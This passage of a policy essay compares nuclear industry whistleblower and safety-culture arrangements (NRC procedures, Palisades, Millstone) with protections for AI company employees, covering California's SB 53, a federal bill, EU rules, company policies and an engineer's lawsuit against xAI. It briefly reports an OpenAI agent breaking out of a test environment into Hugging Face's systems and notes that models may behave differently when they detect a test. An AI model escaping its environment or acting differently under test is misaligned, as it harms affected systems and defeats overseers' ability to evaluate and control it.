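Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* describes Holtec's plan. The company had already held town hall meetings, put up posters and sent messages from senior staff. It had also created an assessment team to interview workers in December, report in January and follow up in February. Site staff could help with records and scheduling, but they could not control who was interviewed, sit in on confidential interviews or change the findings.

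Those rules address the main way a company can distort an assessment of itself. But the plan promised only that evaluators would be independent of the affected departments and of the decisions under review, not of Holtec itself. Little Harbor, the outside firm at Millstone, reported to the NRC and the company at the same time. The February follow-up is also too soon to show much. A month after the report, workers will know what managers have promised but may not have seen how managers react to the next unwelcome concern. A source close to Holtec told The National that the company hoped to be running the reactor by March 2027.

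### How far anyone has tested the measures

To test the accuracy of surveys and allegation counts, a researcher would need another way to identify plants where workers were afraid to raise concerns. The NRC bases its findings, the obvious source, partly on interviews and allegations, so a survey or allegation count may agree with them only because it draws on the same evidence.

Another approach is to check whether plants whose workers give better answers also run better. Morrow and colleagues did this with a survey of US plants by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes safety and reliability. Such comparisons can show whether survey answers are related to anything outside the survey, but they are hard to interpret. Good equipment may lead workers to give better answers, because operators at a reliable plant rarely have to argue with managers about shutting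 it down. A survey of safety culture also covers much more than willingness to raise concerns, and an average for a whole plant would hide two departments like those at Palisades. Serious accidents are so rare that researchers have to compare surveys with lesser problems, which may have different causes.

Under Procedure 71152, NRC inspectors are to look mainly at how a company responded to its safety culture assessment, not at the assessment's method. A company that asks weak questions and acts promptly on the reassuring answers may therefore satisfy the inspectors. In March 2023, an NRC review recommended better training for inspectors on safety culture. It also recommended expanding Procedure 93100 to cover all of safety culture, so that the agency could press companies to act before their performance got much worse.

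The Palisades case at least modestly supports using several measures together. Allegations were rising and the company's own records contained warnings, but neither was enough to show which departments were in trouble. The allegation count also could not show whether the rise came from fear or from the strain of a restart. The NRC identified the two departments only after it sent a team to read the records and talk to people.

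### The 2026 cuts to inspections

On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted to reduce its routine inspections of operating reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut at 38% of baseline inspection hours, including changes made in 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections. The agency justified the cuts by saying that plants had performed better since the current system began in 2000, and that some inspections took a lot of time and found little.

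The second reason does not apply to the inspections of corrective action programs. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, these inspections had produced more findings than any other procedure. NRC staff nevertheless proposed to end the separate team inspection and move its contents into the annual reviews. The Commission kept the team inspection but made the team smaller and told it to concentrate on the corrective action program.

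The earlier version of the procedure, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), shows how much changed.

| | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every two years | Every three years |
| Team size | Four | Two |
| Hours for each team inspection | About 250 | 64–81 |
| Annual follow-up of selected problems, one-reactor site | 4–8 problems, about 71 hours | 7–9 problems, 90–110 hours |
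| Review of the work environment | Part of every team inspection | An optional subject for an annual follow-up |

At a site with one reactor, the team inspection used to average 125 hours a year and now averages about 24. Longer annual follow-ups make up for some of this, so the total for the team inspection, the follow-ups and the twice-yearly trend reviews has fallen by about a third, from about 216 hours a year to 146.

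The change in the last row matters more for workers than the change in hours. Confirming that a plant has a safety-conscious work environment is still an objective of the procedure, but inspectors no longer have to interview workers about it on any schedule. They "may" choose it as one of the year's subjects, but pumps, valves and earlier violations are also candidates. The list of documents for the team to request no longer includes the company's safety culture assessments or its ECP procedures.

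The new version is stricter in one respect. Under the old one, a plant met the standard if workers seemed willing to use at least one of the available channels. The new wording refers to "available avenues" without that qualification, so a department whose workers trust only their supervisors might no longer pass.

The NRC is also raising its threshold for documenting minor problems, and expects to publish fewer findings of very low safety significance. The agency says these findings take time and rarely matter to public safety, and companies must still fix every violation. But the missing condition reports at Palisades were part of such a finding, and under the new criteria inspectors may leave similar evidence of unreported problems out of their public reports.

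Supporters of the cuts can point out that each operating plant still has two resident inspectors, who see far more of its daily work than a visiting team does. The NRC can also still send a team under Procedure 93100 when it has reason to, but somebody has to notice a problem first. At Palisades, the NRC acted partly on findings from its routine inspections. At a plant where workers are too frightened to call the agency, those inspections may be its only source of information.

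## What the nuclear record offers AI company employees

Nuclear plants can expect fewer routine inspections from the NRC, but AI companies in the United States have no equivalent of the NRC. No federal agency licenses them or stations inspectors at their offices. Their employees have some of the same protections as nuclear workers, and most of theirs date from 2024 or later.

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California maintains the software that trains its models. She notices in the release file for a new model that the company tested only an earlier version for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The new version may be no more dangerous, but nobody has checked, and repeating the tests would delay the release by two weeks. She is in much the same position as the technician with the missing weld record.

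### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Several duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act protects a "covered employee" who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate it. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion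 in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem outside that role probably does not qualify, though a colleague who ran the tests probably does. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law's definition of a covered employee also does not mention contractors or former employees. Section 211 does not limit protection by job, so a contractor's technician who reports a bad weld has the same protection as the licensee's chief inspector.

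The engineer still has some protection, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower statute, under which other employees may report violations of the act. Her case would depend on whether the outdated tests were a violation. A large developer must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it. If the framework requires tests on the version that the company releases, she is reporting a violation. Otherwise, she may only be reporting a possible danger.

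California requires large AI companies to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In this respect, California requires more of AI companies than the NRC does of nuclear plants, since no NRC rule requires a licensee to have an employee concerns program.

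The burdens of proof are the same as in Section 211.

A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order as soon as she can show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could help a fired employee sooner than Section 211, under which the technician waited almost a year for a judge to reinstate her.

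SB 53 is weaker on punishment. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes false statements, fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework. The penalty section does not list retaliation, and the act has nothing like the NRC's power to ban a manager from the industry. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credits the act with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights.

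### Protection elsewhere

Congress has not passed a federal AI whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on November 5, 2026, and that Grassley had tried in late September to get the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

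The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had not broken a law. The engineer would therefore have a good claim wherever she worked and whatever her job was. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee in charge of the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office.

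Some state laws unrelated to AI may help too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to California policymakers, favored protecting reports of serious risk whether or not the company had broken its own policy. It cited laws that do so, including a federal law for railroad workers and an Illinois law that covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

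Congress could also weaken the state protections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would set national safety duties for the largest AI developers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's employee protections survived.

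The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's AI Office runs an online reporting tool and is supposed to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be slow to apply it to the AI Act. It is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer who works in California for a company based there.

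### The companies' own policies

AI companies began publishing their whistleblowing policies after a dispute at OpenAI. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees signed the "right to warn" open letter, which asked AI companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited it when they wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment and severance agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators. The NRC bars nuclear employers from making such agreements, and SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

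OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It covers contractors as well as employees and says they may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. Staff can also raise concerns anonymously by phone or online through a hotline that the company introduced in April 2024, according to its web page about the policy, also titled *Raising Concerns Policy*.

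The policy treats two kinds of concerns differently. If someone reports misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of a safety policy, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then assigns an investigator with no conflict of interest and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation, staff may check in with the person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

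The engineer's discovery would probably fall into the other category, "AI safety concerns". The Compliance team would review it with experts to determine whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The team could take it to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the proper people had already considered it. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. A nuclear ECP would try to establish whether the tests were valid, whereas OpenAI's team would check whether someone with authority had considered the question.

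The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, assessed both versions of OpenAI's policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it judged that the new version fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. But AIWI found no appeal process, no clear account of Compliance's independence from the legal department and executives, and no explicit promise of the monthly updates that California requires.

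Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report is about that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). At a nuclear plant, this would be like sending quality concerns to the head of quality assurance, who would understand them but might be judging his own work. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI considered a first among the leading AI companies.

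In December 2025, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published no policy or only fragments. An unpublished policy can still be good. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, scored eight companies' policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Google had the highest average, 4.9, followed by OpenAI with 4.8 and Anthropic with 4.7. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These scores are older than OpenAI's new policy, and they measure only written policies, which at Millstone were a poor guide to how managers behaved.

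### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A former xAI engineer's lawsuit may test California's protections. Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and led its tools for one stage of model training, sued the company on June 9, 2026, according to Berg's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (2026). The details come from his complaint, as reported in Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, and are unproven. Neither xAI nor its parent SpaceX had commented when that article appeared.

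Kim says he repeatedly warned executives that, if released without proper safeguards, the Grok chatbot would almost certainly break the law and help people obtain weapons. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, dismissed the risks and misrepresented data to avoid an audit that EU rules required. Ba fired him in mid-September 2025, before Kim could give a presentation on his safety findings.

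California enacted SB 53 about two weeks later, so Kim has to rely on the state's older whistleblower laws. Even under SB 53, the company could argue that his job did not make him a covered employee. The timing of the firing is the kind of indirect evidence that has helped nuclear workers, though xAI may have had another reason to fire him. His claim about the audit probably fits whistleblower law better than his general warnings because it concerns a specific legal duty.

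His complaint alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one, and that Elon Musk had to intervene.

### The nuclear arrangements and their AI counterparts

| Nuclear industry | AI companies in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 211 protects employees of licensees and contractors who report safety problems | California protects staff with certain jobs, the EU covers breaches of the AI Act, and a federal bill is pending | Partly exists |
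| The employee shows a contributing factor; the employer must rebut it with clear and convincing evidence | California uses the same test | Exists in California |
| The NRC can fine companies for retaliation and ban managers | Employees can sue, but SB 53 has no penalty for managers | Mostly missing |
| Any worker can file a condition report, and the company must correct conditions adverse to quality | Anthropic has a forum for general concerns; SB 53 requires companies to report only serious incidents | Mostly missing |
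| Many plants have an ECP outside line management | OpenAI's Compliance team and Anthropic's scaling officer handle reports | Partly exists |
| The NRC or a consultant can interview workers about whether they feel free to speak | Outside groups score the policies; Anthropic promises external reviews | Mostly missing |
| The NRC takes allegations and can order corrections | The EU's AI Office can do both; California's attorney general can take reports and seek penalties | Partly exists |

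The lack of condition reports may matter most. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The acid on the Davis-Besse reactor vessel injured nobody and would not have met such a standard.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the closest counterpart to a corrective action program, a forum where staff suggest safety improvements. It also describes an emergency alert system and the anonymous channel. A forum becomes a corrective action program only if someone ranks each suggestion, assigns it and has to close it.

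The case for copying the nuclear arrangements assumes that employees see hazards before outsiders do, that fear or a sense of futility keeps some of them quiet, that a protected channel brings out reports they would not otherwise make, and that somebody can make the company act on those reports. AI companies have published too little for anyone to test these assumptions directly, so the argument is an inference from one industry to another.

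### Whether employees see hazards first

Employees at nuclear plants often knew about safety problems. An ironworker at Callaway knew about the badly spaced reinforcing bars, and Davis-Besse's own staff reported the rust. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly argues that many catastrophic risks from AI could emerge while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. Only employees would know if the company had tested the wrong version of a model.

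But outsiders can examine AI products more easily than a reactor. Once a company releases a model, thousands of people can try to make it misbehave. Victims may also notice problems first. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software platform. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it. OpenAI's staff, though, could have known earlier that the company had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test.

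There may also be hazards that no employee has seen and so none can report. A welder can look at a weld, but the people who train a model often cannot predict what it will do, and a model might behave differently when it detects a test. The premise is therefore strongest for unreleased models and for the company's own conduct, such as skipped tests or misleading reports.

### Whether fear or futility keeps them quiet

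The evidence here is thin. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post, reports that in interviews with current and former insiders, many employees did not know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but gives no count. Campaigners' interviews can show that some staff are afraid, but not how many. The NRC would want to know whether at least 20% of a department gave negative survey answers, and no AI company has published a survey that would show this.

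Employees have reasons to hesitate before raising concerns inside their companies. American technology companies usually employ people at will, which AIWI thinks may make a company's promise not to retaliate unenforceable unless a law backs it. The Supreme Court has ruled that the federal law that rewards reports to the SEC does not protect people who report only inside their company. Nuclear workers in some states had a similar gap in protection until 1992.

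AIWI also cites SEC figures from outside the AI industry. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who did so accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation, but the real ratio could be quite different. It makes sense that internal reporters would face more retaliation, because a company is less likely to punish someone if it doesn't know they reported it.

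The risk is greater in AI because of how employees are paid. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in shares that she will receive only if she stays. If the company fires her and she wins a year later under the federal bill, double back pay on her salary would be $600,000. Unless she also got her job back or the judge counted the shares, she would lose far more than she recovered. AIWI advises employees to check their equity agreements for terms that let the company take shares back.

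The small job market is a weaker reason. Only a few companies train the largest models, and a reputation for reporting an employer could follow someone to all of them. But experienced AI engineers are in demand, and many could probably afford to be out of work for longer than an ironworker could. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety. An employee who can easily leave may also resign without telling the company what she saw, so the NRC's advice to interview departing workers would suit AI companies.

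Employees' belief that reporting is futile may be a bigger problem than fear. OpenAI warns that not every safety concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith. The warning is honest, but it could also lead staff to conclude that reporting changes nothing, as the mechanics with the sticking valve did.

### Whether a protected channel would bring reports out

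The best nuclear evidence is that the number of concerns raised with the company at Millstone doubled in 1997, though the shutdown may explain part of the increase. Millstone had also had a concerns office for years that workers distrusted, so the existence of an anonymous line at an AI company proves little. *Call on AI Companies* complained that no major AI company published data on outcomes. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymized annual figures in January 2027, but they will cover only the employee reports that reach the state.

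Anonymous reporting may protect AI staff less than they expect. If only four people have opened a release file, the company can guess who reported outdated tests, even if the reporting software hides the name. Nuclear workers have the same problem, but when they report ordinary defects, the large number of condition reports protects them.

An AI company could try to reproduce this. If 3,000 employees filed reports at the rate estimated for Davis-Besse, about five each a year, the company would receive 15,000 a year. At two hours each, that is 30,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. Secrecy is a harder problem. Nuclear plants let much of the workforce read condition reports, but an AI company may not want most of its staff to know what an unreleased model can do. It could restrict sensitive reports to a small group, but then fewer people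 would be able to notice when several teams report the same problem.

Transformer describes executives' worry that staff would feel free to leak trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or that the company would become unmanageable. This objection is serious for disclosures to the press, which OpenAI's policy treats as misconduct if unauthorized, but much weaker for reports to a regulator. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to consider the risk to trade secrets before passing the reports on.

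TVA's dispute with the NRC over Joseph Shea and Erin Henderson lends some support to the industry's other fear, that employees will use safety channels as a weapon. By protecting an employee's report but not their poor work, the law reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Disagreement about the hazard is harder to deal with. Inspectors can X-ray a weld, but experts may look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An anonymous line is poorly suited to such disagreements, and a formal technical review like the NRC's Differing Views Program would work better.

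Nuclear experts disagreed too, but George Galatis could point to a limit in Millstone's license, so he could be right about the violation even if he was wrong about the danger. An AI employee has fewer written limits to point to, and her employer wrote most of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report which found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, so conduct that counted as a breach last year may be allowed today.

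### Who could make the company act

Northeast Utilities rebuilt its ECP at Millstone only when it needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors. The results were harder to see at Salem–Hope Creek and Watts Bar, where the NRC relied mainly on a letter. The nuclear record therefore supports protected channels most strongly where a regulator can keep the plant shut.

The nearest equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI is the European Commission's AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test developers' general-purpose models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. An employee could tell the AI Office which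 documents to demand. However, the office has no resident inspectors, and developers do not need a license from it before training a model.

American officials have less legal authority but have sometimes acted abruptly. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. It also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted the controls by the end of the month, after critics had questioned their legal basis. The episode shows that the government can stop a release, but an employee could not count on her report leading it to do so, since no agency has a duty to evaluate such reports.

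Congress may create such a duty. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organizations, which could perhaps also receive employees' concerns. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on the largest models. But the firm warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

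Fast release schedules make the lack of a regulator a bigger problem. If the engineer files her concern three weeks before the release, OpenAI's 30-day limit for a first update on misconduct reports would expire nine days after the release, and the policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. The first monthly update under SB 53 would also come too late. An NRC allegation review board would be no faster unless staff saw an urgent hazard, because it normally meets within 30 days.

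At a nuclear plant, the senior operator who reads a condition report can take the equipment out of service the same day. An AI company could give a duty officer similar power to hold a release. The officer would only need to check whether the tests in the file were for the model about to ship, not judge whether the model was dangerous. In the engineer's case, a hold would delay the release by two weeks, and managers would press the officer to approve it, as they pressed the operators at Watts Bar.

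A company could adopt several other nuclear practices without waiting for a law. It could open its anonymous channel to everyone, let a concerns office keep a case open until the office was satisfied, and hire an outside assessor who reported to the board and a regulator at the same time, as Little Harbor did at Millstone. But a company can drop whatever it adopts voluntarily, as Northeast Utilities dropped the recommendations of its own studies before 1996.

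California's law offers a partial remedy. A large developer that wrote the duty officer's power into its published framework would have to follow that framework, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If it overruled the officer without changing the framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales.
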